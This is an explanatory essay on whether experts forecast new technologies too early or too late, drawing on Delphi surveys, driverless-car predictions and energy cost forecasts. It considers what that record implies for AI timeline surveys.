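# Do experts predict new technology too early or too late, and what does the record imply for AI forecasts?

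## What it means for a forecast to be too early or too late

Technology forecasting means predicting when a machine, material or technique will arrive, how well it will perform and how fast it will spread. People have done it for more than a century, but it became an organised discipline only after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its armed forces. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), modern practice arguably began with *Toward New Horizons*, a 1945 report for the US Army Air Forces.

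In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The pooled answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Anyone who has to plan around that date will want to know whether to accept it or move it earlier or later.

Many people would move an AI forecast's date later because they think technologists always over-promise, while others would move it earlier. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that most forecasters had expected slower progress than occurred. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their own dates earlier. They now think that, barring a deliberate slowdown,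 2027 will probably be the year when an AI company would rather have automated researchers alone than the best human team without AI.

Shifting experts' forecasts earlier or later to correct them makes sense only if experts have tended to err in one direction. In principle, someone can check this by comparing the dates in old forecasts with the dates when the events happened.

### The sign of an error

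The signed timing error of a forecast is the year the event happened minus the year forecast:

signed timing error = year of event − year forecast

If the result is positive, the forecast was too early. If it is negative, the forecast was too late. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, used the same measure to score several hundred old forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In Mullins's example, a forecaster expects a technology in 1990 and it emerges in 1987. The error is −3, so the forecast was three years too late. Where a forecaster gave a range of dates, Mullins counted from the midpoint. Dropping the minus sign leaves the size of the error without its direction. (The calculation needs an event that has happened, which leaves out every forecast still waiting for one.)

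"Early" and "late" are easy to mix up because they can describe either the forecast or the event. When a technology arrives earlier than predicted, the forecast was too late.

"Optimistic" is worse because it can describe either how soon someone expects a technology or how good they expect its effects to be, whereas "too early" and "too late" describe only timing. Mullins calls a positive error optimistic, and Todd writes that the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, meaning that they expected progress to come faster than it did. But in the survey by Grace and colleagues, the "net optimists" are the 68% of respondents who thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, whenever it comes. The two senses roughly coincide for a technology that everyone wants, such as a cure for a disease, but differ when people fear the technology. A researcher who expects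 superhuman AI in 2028 and expects it to be a catastrophe is optimistic only in the first sense.

### Lean, scatter and overconfidence

A set of forecasts can go wrong in three separate ways, each needing a different remedy. Suppose that in 1980 an expert predicted arrival dates for five technologies, A to E, and gave a range around each date that the expert thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual date. The table compares these invented forecasts with two ways history might have gone.

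| Technology | Date forecast | 80% range | Event, scattered history | Error | Event, leaning history | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1990 | 1987–1993 | 1998 | +8 | 1997 | +7 |
| B | 1992 | 1989–1995 | 1986 | −6 | 1998 | +6 |
| C | 1995 | 1992–1998 | 1996 | +1 | 2001 | +6 |
| D | 2000 | 1996–2004 | 1991 | −9 | 2005 | +5 |
| E | 2005 | 2000–2010 | 2011 | +6 | 2011 | +6 |

The average error is six years in both histories if we ignore the signs, but the signed average is zero in the scattered history and +6 in the leaning one. The signed average is the lean, the tendency of errors to fall on one side. Scatter is how widely the errors spread around that average. They range from −9 to +8 in the scattered history, but only from +5 to +7 in the leaning one.

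Moving the forecast dates is justified only if past errors lean in one direction. Adding six years to every forecast cuts the average size of the error from 6 years to 0.4 in the leaning history, but raises it from 6 years to 6.8 in the scattered history.

Overconfidence means giving ranges that are too narrow. An 80% range should contain the event about four times in five. In the scattered history, the expert's ranges contain only one of the five events (technology C), and moving them all by the same number of years would not fix this, so the expert needed wider ranges. In the leaning history, the ranges contain none of the events, but moving them all six years later would make them contain all five, so they were wide enough but too early. A bad score on ranges therefore doesn't by itself show which fault the forecaster had.

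A hit rate, the share of forecasts that count as correct under some rule, also doesn't show whether forecasts tend to be too early or too late. Mullins counted a forecast as a success if its error was no more than 30% of its horizon, the number of years between making the forecast and the date it names. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Under this rule, the single dates in the table give two successes out of five in both histories, so a 40% hit rate alone is no reason to move a date earlier or later.

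Scatter also makes a lean hard to detect. For five errors as widely spread as those in the scattered history, the standard error of the average (roughly, how far it might be off by chance) is about 3.3 years. The average could therefore easily be zero even if there were a real lean of three years either way. Larger samples help if the forecasts are reasonably independent of one another.

### From quantities to years

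Many forecasts give a quantity for a fixed date, such as the price of a solar panel in 2030 or an AI system's score on a test. The timing error is the year the quantity actually reached the forecast level minus the year it was forecast to reach it. If an analyst forecast a certain cost for 2030 and the cost fell that far in 2024, the error is 2024 − 2030 = −6, so the forecast was six years too late. A forecast that was too high was too late if it was for cost and too early if it was for performance.

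The same error in a forecast can amount to a few years or many, depending on how fast the quantity changes. Suppose a cost halves every two years and, in the target year, is a quarter of what the analyst forecast. It reached the forecast level four years earlier, so the forecast was four years too late. If the cost takes ten years to halve, the same error makes the forecast twenty years too late. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about the level of a fast-changing quantity but only slightly wrong about the date, and the reverse can happen when the quantity changes slowly.

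In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025, so the 2026 forecast was at least a year too late. By September 2026 the score was 94%, which Todd counts as more than three years ahead of the 2030 forecast. The score had not yet reached 97%, so it was too soon to say exactly how far off the 2030 forecast was, but it was clearly too late as well.

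### What has to happen, and to whom it matters

A forecast's timing error also depends on whether the scorer dates the event by capability, meaning what a technology can be shown to do, or by deployment, meaning its routine use at scale. Mullins gives the example of flying cars. Engineers had built some by 2010, so a forecast that they would exist by then was correct, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then was wrong. They still weren't commonplace when Mullins wrote in 2018. Someone who remembers only that "experts predicted flying cars" could score the same prediction as a success or a failure.

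Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this confusion by telling respondents, "Think feasibility, not adoption", but they suspect that some thought about adoption anyway. The same distinction appears in current arguments about AI. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and staff at the AI company Anthropic about both AI's abilities and its economic effects. The staff expected much faster progress. More than half of them expected that by 2030 AI could handle 80% or more of the work they do now, but only 5% of US workers expected this of their own jobs. Yet the link between people's expectations for their own job and for unemployment was very similar in the two groups. Todd, whose mathematics forecasts were far too late, agreed with most forecasters that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and was right. Because the same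 person can be too late about capability and about right on deployment, pooling the two kinds of forecast can hide a tendency to be early or late that exists in only one of them.

### Who the experts are and how researchers collect their forecasts

Grace and colleagues define an expert as someone who had published in one of six leading AI journals and conferences in the previous year. They point out that these people are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Other projects define experts differently. The monthly panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also includes superforecasters, who were selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters may know little about the technology, so it makes sense to score them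 separately.

The choice of which experts to ask could itself bias the forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the methods, warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who think highly of their field's potential. People who doubt that a technology will ever work seldom spend their careers on it. Older studies of forecasting define expert forecasts more loosely. Of the 435 forecasts that Mullins checked, only 61 came from asking experts directly. Most of the rest came from models, scenarios and trend analyses by bodies such as NASA and the United Nations, which are expert forecasts only in the sense that specialists produced them.

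The simplest method is to ask one specialist, but the National Research Council describes this as especially vulnerable to bias. Asking a group in one room brings in more knowledge, but a forceful member can sway the others and people drift towards agreement. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation set up to advise the US Air Force, developed the Delphi survey to avoid this. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and give their reasons. The organisers send them a summary of the group's answers, and each expert may then revise their own. After several rounds, or once the answers stop changing, the organisers report the median. In an early Delphi survey, which Gordon and Helmer reported in 1964, RAND asked participants to list urgently needed breakthroughs that they thought feasible within 50 years.

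Answers in a Delphi survey are supposed to converge over successive rounds, and critics worry that this suppresses useful dissent. Experts who have seen each other's answers may also settle on a wrong date as readily as on a right one, so a narrow final spread is weak evidence of accuracy.

Expert elicitation uses structured interviews or surveys to obtain probabilities instead of a single best guess. The questions can be conditional. For example, METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to suppose that AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and to estimate the probability that AI progress would then more than triple in speed.

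Trend extrapolation relies less on opinion. The forecaster extends a measured curve, such as computing power over time, which works as long as the causes of the trend persist. The forecaster still has to use judgement to choose which curve to extend and from what starting point.

### Median dates

Surveys of AI researchers usually report a median date, the year by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within a certain number of years. They fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves across respondents and took the year at which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. The 2047 date is therefore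 partly a product of the analysis, and possibly no respondent gave it.

If a forecaster has no bias toward early or late dates, about half of events should arrive before the forecaster's median date and half after. A single miss, even by many years, is therefore weak evidence of bias if the forecaster's range was wide.

It also matters whether the date being scored is a median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, and many readers took its title as a prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year comes before the median when the probabilities have a long tail to the right, as they tend to when an event could come soon but could also take decades. Scoring most-likely years as though they were medians therefore makes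 forecasts look too early on average, even if the forecaster's probabilities were perfect.

### Four views of the record

People who have looked at past technology forecasts disagree about what they show. Some think experts predict too early, because they over-promise or overlook obstacles, so readers should move the predicted dates later. Others think experts predict too late, because they underrate how quickly progress builds on itself, so readers should move the dates earlier. A third view is that the errors fall about evenly on both sides, so the dates can stay where they are, but the ranges around them should probably be wider. A fourth is that the forecasts anyone has managed to score are too few, too vague or too unrepresentative to show whether experts tend to be early or late.

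## The view that experts predict too early

People who think experts predict too early usually begin with the fact that few experts doubt their own field. Specialists also know more about why a technology should work than about the regulators, prices, rivals and customers that might delay it. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has founded several robot companies, says in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) that many people wrongly expect new research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change to move at the same speed.

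There are many examples, including the innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener wrongly expected by 2000 and the promises of AI's founders.

A forecast can also miss by more years when it is too early than when it is too late. One made in 2018 for 2028 can be at most ten years too late, because the event can't come before the forecast is made, but it can be too early by any number of years. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, adds that outside events usually delay new technologies. His example is the rocket company Blue Origin, which in January 2026 paused its tourist flights for two years to concentrate on reaching the Moon. A few very long delays can make the average error positive even when half of the events come before their forecast dates, so a positive average on its own is weaker evidence for this view than it looks.

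### Self-rated experts in Austria and Germany

If commitment to a field makes people optimistic, the most specialised respondents in a survey should be more optimistic than the rest. Tichy tested this in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (2002), using Germany's 1993 and Austria's 1998 national Delphi surveys.

The Austrian project ran from 1996 to 1998 with a standard horizon of 15 years. According to *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003), about 250 experts sat on its panels. The technology panels prepared a two-round survey of 1,127 people from research, business, government and user groups. *Delphi Austria*, the Austrian Academy of Sciences' summary of the project, counts nearly 300 technical and organisational innovations in seven fields, including transport, organic food and medical technology for older people.

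Tichy found that the higher people rated their own knowledge, the more optimistic they were. Among those who gave themselves top ratings, people in business were more optimistic than academics and officials. The bias was stronger for organisational innovations and for the least pioneering ones. This fits Tichy's explanation that experts are too involved in their field and underestimate how hard it is to put an innovation into practice and spread it, since those steps are most of the work for a modest innovation.

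However, Tichy compared the experts' forecasts with one another, not with what happened. In 2002, most of the 15 years covered by the Austrian survey were still to come. If the top-rated experts expected a technology in 2006, the others expected it in 2010, and it came in 2005, the top-rated experts would have been both more optimistic and more accurate. Tichy's measure of optimism also includes how innovative the experts thought an idea was and who might lead in exploiting it, neither of which concerns timing.

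*Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight* (Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues, 2019) compared experts' judgements in a study of the medical device industry with outcomes five years later. It found both false positives (technologies that did worse than the experts expected) and false negatives (technologies that did better). Experts who were simply over-optimistic would have produced few false negatives, but one kind of error could still outnumber the other, so the finding doesn't rule out an overall bias in one direction. A follow-up, *Expert biases in technology foresight* (2020), reviews the psychological literature on such biases but doesn't compare any further forecasts with outcomes.

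### Japan's national surveys

Japan has run a national Delphi survey about every five years since 1971. The organisers ask experts when each of several hundred developments will come about over the next 30 years or so. Panels of specialists later reviewed the first five surveys and marked each development as fully realised, partly realised or not realised. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that about 70% had been at least partly realised by the end of 2009.

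That figure combines surveys of different ages. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (Institute for Future Engineering, 未来工学研究所, 2011) gives each survey's realization rate 17 or 18 years after it was published.

| Survey | Topics in survey | Assessed in | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
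| 1982 | 800 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The hit rate for the 1992 survey is 10% if only fully realised forecasts count, and 68% if partly realised ones are included. The survey can therefore be cited either as evidence that experts over-promise or in their defence.

The fall from 28% to 10% may reflect changes in the questions as well as growing over-optimism. In the 1971 survey, experts expected 24% of the topics to be realised relatively soon, compared with 2% in the 1992 survey. From the third survey on, more topics concerned widespread use, which assessors find hard to judge and often mark as partly realised.

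The Institute for Future Engineering's later *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) found a similar overall result, with about 70% of 1,596 topics realised at least partly. The topics came mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys, plus 147 from the fifth that earlier assessors had marked as unrealised. Assessors searched press releases and news reports, sent the unclear cases to a network of experts and settled the rest in meetings.

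Like other hit rates, these percentages don't show whether the wrong forecasts were too early or too late. The panels who assessed the first five surveys didn't compare the forecast year with the actual year, because they often couldn't tell when a topic had been realised. An unrealised topic also might not have been due yet. The first two surveys are the exception, because they looked no further than 2000 and 2005. If experts had dated a topic within those limits and it was still unrealised in 2009, they had predicted it too early or it will never be realised.

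Yokoo gives some evidence on each side. Preventing the spread of cancer is the clearest example of a predicted date that kept moving later. In 1977 experts expected practical techniques by 1993. In 1992 they expected them by 2007 or 2011, depending on which group answered. In the ninth survey, completed in 2010, they expected a drug by 2023 and general clinical use by 2032. The event stayed roughly 15 years away throughout. People also joke that nuclear fusion is always 30 years off, but a joke isn't a scored set of forecasts. Even the cancer example is weaker evidence than it looks, because organisers tend to repeat a question when the event hasn't happened yet, so the repeated questions are mostly ones where the forecasts failed.

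But 20 to 30% of the topics that experts had expected to come about after the assessment had already done so, at least partly. In the life science section of the 1992 survey, experts had dated 46 topics after 2010, and assessors found that 29 of them were at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In the sixth survey, experts expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015, but researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep shortly after the experts answered. In energy and space, where many topics also had distant dates, only one or two came early.

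The Japanese surveys therefore show that experts were often too early, but not that they were too early more often than too late. The surveys' second rounds are weak evidence that experts tend to predict too early. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba found that the expected date moved two or three years later for around 20% of topics after experts saw the group's answers and reconsidered. Some of the first answers may have been hasty, although the second ones aren't necessarily more accurate.

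### Driverless cars

Executives' forecasts for driverless cars fit the view much better. Brooks reproduces 20 predictions by senior executives, collected in 2017, about when such cars would arrive. Eighteen gave a date of 2025 or earlier. By Brooks's standard, none of those 18 had come true by January 2026, and some were seven years overdue. Press coverage had become critical by then, and the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) complained of "relentless promises by commercial tech promoters".

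Yet driverless taxis do exist. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had about 1,800 vehicles in five US cities in August 2025, according to estimates that Brooks quotes. It planned to add five more cities in 2026. It stopped using freeways that May after several safety incidents, but in the summer Brooks still thought it would meet its plan. Amazon's Zoox ran a much smaller service in San Francisco and Las Vegas. Tesla's taxis still had employees on board or following in another car. General Motors had closed its service, Cruise, in December 2024, about a year after one of the cars dragged an injured pedestrian along the road and the company suspended the service.

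Brooks doesn't count Waymo's service as driverless because people still help the cars. When the executives made their promises, a self-driving car meant one that needed no human control, even from a distance. Waymo has remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and it pays gig workers to close doors that passengers leave open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent staff so many requests for confirmation at dark signals that stationary Waymos blocked intersections.

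A passenger might reasonably use a looser standard and call a taxi driverless if nobody is in it to drive. The choice of standard greatly changes how accurate the forecasts look. In 2018 Brooks predicted that a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would come to a major US city no earlier than 2032. By the start of 2025 he conceded that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this". If that service counts, Brooks's date was at least eight years too late, and an executive who promised such a service for 2020 was four years too early. If it doesn't, the executive's prediction has still not come true and Brooks may yet be right.

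Brooks did better on deployment. He predicted that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He now scores this as correct even on the looser standard, because Waymo would have to go from ten cities to fifty in 2027. The promoters' worst errors were about how quickly a working service would spread, as we would expect if this view is right.

Brooks says the rest of his record has "held up pretty well", with a slight tendency to optimism. But most of his predictions take the form "no earlier than". Under his scoring rules (Brooks 2019), such a prediction counts as accurate once the year arrives without the event, however much longer the event then takes, so it can be scored as too late but never as too early. For instance, he predicted that electric cars would not make up 30% of US car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so the prediction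 will count as accurate, even though Brooks himself calls it "probably wildly optimistic".

His predictions with a deadline are a fairer test of whether he was too early. Although many readers in 2018 took him for a pessimist, he expected space tourists to be making short flights more than once a week by 2026. Both companies in the business have paused their flights, so that prediction was too early. He also expected a major city to ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, and now thinks that date is in "grave danger".

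He has also underestimated progress. He did not foresee how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times eight years later. In January 2024 he warned that another AI winter, meaning a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner". None followed, and Todd's review found that most forecasters went on to underestimate AI progress.

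### Do the causes affect all experts or only promoters?

The executives were selling something, whereas most researchers who answer a survey aren't building the technology they are asked about. Whether the driverless-car record is a reason to distrust such a survey depends on why the executives were wrong.

One possible reason is the planning fallacy, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's name for people's habit of underestimating how long a task will take even when they know similar tasks have overrun. Kahneman and Tversky thought planners imagine the task going well instead of drawing on past experience. In an experiment that Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published in 1994, 37 psychology students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average but took 56, longer even than their average worst-case estimate of 49 days.

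But when Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict how long other people's tasks would take, the observers tended to guess too long. Research on innovation finds a similar difference between judging one's own work and judging other people's. *Forecasting the Success of Innovation* (Greve, 2016) reports that people who create things predict an innovation's success better than managers do, except when the innovation is their own. *The Ideator's Bias* (2019) links employees' tendency to overrate their own ideas to the confidence they get from their role in the firm. Both papers concern an idea's value or success, not its date. Still, the planning fallacy is a good reason to move a company's date for its own product later, but little reason to do the same to a researcher's date for something other people will build.

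Predictions of early dates also attract money and publicity. A company that promises a product next year may win investors and customers who would not wait 15 years for it. In October 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company's taxi service in Austin would grow to 500 vehicles by the end of the year. By November he was talking of doubling the fleet, which would have brought it to about 60.

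It is hard to tell this kind of salesmanship from sincere optimism. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues tried to separate the two for large transport projects, where forecasts of cost and demand were often badly wrong, especially for railways. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes how they tested technical, psychological and political-economic explanations for the errors. Honest technical mistakes should fall on both sides of the true figure, so errors that persistently favor one side suggest that planners either fool themselves or shade the figures to get a project approved.

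Incentives should matter less in an anonymous survey, because no respondent can win attention with a bold date, but they don't disappear. After the Austrian survey, the government set up a programme of research centres, and most of the proposals it selected were in fields the survey had marked as promising. Respondents who wanted money for their field therefore had some reason to rate its prospects highly, even anonymously. Tichy's finding that business people were the most optimistic is consistent with this incentive, but equally consistent with sincere enthusiasm.

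Promoters aren't always too early, either. Waymo said it would open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and it did. It was promising to repeat within months what it already did elsewhere, so there was less to get wrong, and a wrong forecast would soon have been exposed.

Another explanation is that forecasters tend to imagine every necessary step going smoothly, a mistake that even those with no vested interest could make. Suppose a technology needs five things to go right, each with an independent 80% chance of happening on time. The chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, but a forecaster who finds each step likely may feel that the whole plan is likely too. Now suppose the steps must happen in sequence, and each takes two years if it goes well and five if it doesn't. The plan takes ten years if everything goes well but 13 on average, so a forecaster who gives the ten-year date will be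 three years too early on average.

However, the calculation can also understate the chance of success, because the steps may not be independent. If one cause, such as cheaper computing, drives all five, the chance that they all succeed could be as high as 80%. There may also be more than one route to the same result. If two independent routes each have a 33% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 55%. Japan's surveys include such cases. In 1992 experts expected a digital telephone network called ISDN to cover almost every country by 2004. It didn't, because a different technology overtook it, but the online services that experts had been forecasting since 1971 still arrived. The experts had correctly predicted the use but not the method. Apreda and colleagues likewise trace the errors in the medical device study to experts' failure to think consistently about what a device does,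 apart from how it works.

So the chain argument is strongest against forecasts of one specific design, and weaker when any design would do. It is also weaker against trend extrapolation, because the trend already includes past delays.

The last explanation is that experts attend to technical problems and forget regulation, cost and adoption. This should lead technical specialists to predict deployment too early, whether or not they have anything to sell, but it gives no reason to expect the same error about capability. Driverless cars fit this explanation fairly well. The Japanese results fit less well, because assessors most often blamed technical problems when a topic failed to come about, so many of the experts who were too early had underestimated problems in their own specialty. In medicine and health care, technical problems were the reason for more than 75% of failures. Cost mattered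 more in energy, transport and construction, and social obstacles were more common in the first two surveys.

Tichy's results also fit this explanation poorly. People in business ought to know more about costs and customers than academics do, so if not knowing about these were the main cause of excessive optimism, business people's forecasts should have been more cautious. They were the most optimistic, which suggests that having a stake in a technology matters more than not knowing what its customers will pay.

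## The view that experts predict too late

Over the past two decades, people who develop solar panels and wind turbines have mostly predicted cheap power too late, although they too have a stake in their technologies and might be expected to promise it too soon. The costs of solar panels, wind power and batteries fell as far as experts had forecast, but years sooner. This record is the best evidence that experts predict too late, partly because analysts publish costs every year, so nobody has to argue about whether costs have reached the forecast level.

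*The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts that technology forecasts are generally far too optimistic, but gives older examples of technologies whose success surprised people, sometimes including their inventors, such as railways, cars, computers and mobile phones. The speed of the COVID-19 vaccines also surprised many people. But surprise is weak evidence that experts predicted too late unless someone compares the outcome with dated forecasts made beforehand. Such forecasts exist in energy, where experts gave dates and probabilities that other researchers later scored.

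### Experts and trend lines

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared two kinds of forecast with actual 2019 costs for the six energy technologies where they had what they needed for both. One kind came from expert elicitations, and the other from formulas that continue a past trend, starting from various past years. CMCC, a climate research centre that took part in the study, reports in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the longest horizon was ten years and that the study's database includes 25 sets of elicitation results from 2007 to 2016.

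For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts of 2019 costs were higher than the actual costs, so the experts expected costs to fall later than they did. The experts were also overconfident. Some of their 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost, but the formulas' ranges contained it much more often.

The formulas also predicted too late, and their error can't be explained by concern for reputation or a lack of imagination. They forecast costs that were too high because costs were falling faster than their own past trend. At least some of the experts' error therefore probably came from a real acceleration that was hard to foresee. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause of the acceleration was a change in the whole energy sector, brought about by policies and by social and market forces.

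Five out of six is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, and the six technologies were independent, five or more would be too high about 11% of the time. The technologies are in fact correlated, and the study covers only one period, as Laura Diaz Anadon, who co-wrote it, warns.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

The formulas that Meng and colleagues tested are versions of two simple rules. Moore's law, in its general form, holds that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage every year:

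cost after t years = starting cost × e^(−mt)

The constant m sets how fast the cost falls. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, ties the cost to experience instead of time. Each time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles, the cost falls by a fixed percentage:

cost = starting cost × (cumulative production ÷ starting cumulative production)^(−w)

For example, Hoekstra and Alkemade (2025), in *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, estimate that the price of a battery pack falls by 28% with each doubling of cumulative production, which makes w about 0.47. Suppose a pack costs $100 per kilowatt-hour today. It would cost $72 after one doubling, $52 after two and $37 after three. They put production growth at 60% a year. If cumulative production grows at that rate, it doubles about every 18 months, and the price falls by 20% a year. This matches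 the fall over the past decade that Woodwell Climate (2026), a US research centre, reports from international data.

If production keeps growing at 60% a year, both laws forecast about $33 after five years. If growth slows to 15%, Moore's law still forecasts $33, but Wright's law forecasts $72.

In practice, production has usually grown steadily enough for the choice between Wright's law and Moore's law to matter little. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested both laws on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. They fitted each law to the data up to some past date and compared its forecasts with what followed. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind.

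Small differences in the assumed rate of cost decline cause large timing errors. A cost that falls 20% a year halves in about three years. A forecaster who expects it to fall 5% a year will predict that halving takes more than 13 years, about ten years too late.

### Solar panels

For *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies* (2008), Curtright, Morgan and Keith asked 18 specialists in 2007 about the future price of solar modules, meaning the panels without wiring or installation. The cheapest modules then sold for around $2.50 to $3.50 per watt of peak output. They asked how likely the price was to fall to $0.30, roughly the level at which they thought solar could compete as a bulk source of low-carbon electricity. The first respondents called this "way too low", so they added an easier target of $1.20.

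All 18 experts gave at least a 70% chance of $1.20 by 2030, and most were certain of it. Only seven thought $0.30 was more likely than not by 2030, and only ten by 2050. One said that "a buck-twenty is easy" but "under a buck is going to be hard".

The cost has since fallen far below both targets. The research firm Rethink Energy estimates, according to the trade publication pv Europe, that producing a silicon module in China costs $154 per kilowatt, or about 15 cents per watt. Buyers pay more than the production cost, but a price almost twice as high would still have met the $0.30 target. Eight of the 18 experts gave at most a 50% chance of reaching that target by 2050, so their median dates were 2050 or later, more than 20 years too late.

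Two other results from the survey bear on why the experts were wrong. Curtright and colleagues found no clear trend for people who rated their own expertise highly to be more optimistic. Tichy had found such a trend in the Austrian and German surveys, so it isn't universal. Curtright and colleagues also asked 14 of the experts for price ranges in 2030 under four policies, one of which multiplied deployment by ten. Six of them gave ranges for crystalline silicon, the established technology. The lowest price any of the six thought possible under any policy was $0.20.

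Projections from large computer models of the energy system were less accurate than the experts' forecasts. For *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues collected 2,905 projections from nine teams of how fast the cost of installing solar would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The cost actually fell 15% a year. At that rate, it took about 20 months to fall as far as the average projection had it falling in ten years, so the average projection was about eight years too late.

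The 2,905 projections are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because projections from the same model share most of their assumptions. The modellers also say that their projections describe what would follow from certain policies and aren't forecasts. That defence would be stronger if only the projections that assumed weak policies had been too slow. But Way and colleagues also looked at the scenarios with the strongest climate policies and fastest innovation from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, and from several climate-policy models. Those scenarios still consistently overestimated solar costs.

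One reason is that many modellers set a floor below which a technology's cost could never fall. They needed some limit because a model that uses Wright's law can otherwise project solar power being built faster than any real society could build it. But real costs repeatedly fell below these floors. Such limits can only make a model more pessimistic about new technologies, so the errors they cause won't cancel out across models.

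The IEA's solar forecasts were too late on deployment as well as cost. According to Woodwell Climate, over the past 15 years its projections have repeatedly underestimated how much solar power the world would install.

By contrast, Way and colleagues report that a 2010 forecast of 2020 solar costs made with Wright's law was far more accurate than any of the IEA's or the climate models' projections. They also describe a test of roughly 6,000 such forecasts for 50 technologies, in which a version of the law with error ranges was about as accurate as those ranges implied, up to 20 years ahead.

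Forecasters have learned from this to some extent. In *Are we too pessimistic?*, Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 studies published since 2020 and found that their projections were closer to the historical trend than older ones. Yet most of the costs projected for 2050 were near those already observed. For large solar plants in the United States, the projected cost in 2050 was 30% higher than the current cost.

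### Wind power and batteries

Wind power is a rare case where the people who ran an expert survey later checked its forecasts themselves. In 2015 a team led by Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, asked wind experts around the world about the levelised cost of wind power, which is the lifetime cost of a project divided by the electricity it produces. In their median scenario, the experts expected this cost to fall by 24 to 30% by 2030. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) reports estimates that it had already fallen by 28 to 36% on land and 28 to 49% offshore by 2019. The median forecast was therefore roughly 11 years too late.

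The team had also asked the experts for a low-cost scenario with only a 10% chance of being beaten, and actual costs fell further than that too. The experts knew that bigger turbines would be the main source of savings, but underestimated how soon they would come. They expected the typical North American turbine to grow from 1.9 megawatts in 2014 to 3.25 in 2030, and US turbines achieved 44% of that increase in the first five of the 16 years.

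Interest rates and steel prices fell during those years, and survey respondents had been told to ignore such changes. But Wiser and colleagues calculate that adjusting for them closes only a small part of the gap for onshore wind, perhaps 5% of the cost. They suspect that experts also underestimated the downward pressure on prices once governments made developers compete in auctions.

Wright's law would not have helped here. Onshore costs fell by 35 to 46% per doubling of capacity between 2014 and 2019, two to four times the long-term rate. Some studies showed offshore costs rising from 2000 to 2014, so a trend line would probably have pointed upwards. The experts at least foresaw that offshore costs would start to fall. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) concludes that virtually all forecasts from around 2015 were wrong.

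The more accurate experts on onshore wind tended to know about whole systems rather than single components, and about several regions. They had also given wider ranges. Whether someone worked in business, government or a university made no detectable difference to accuracy, although in Tichy's surveys business people had been the most optimistic.

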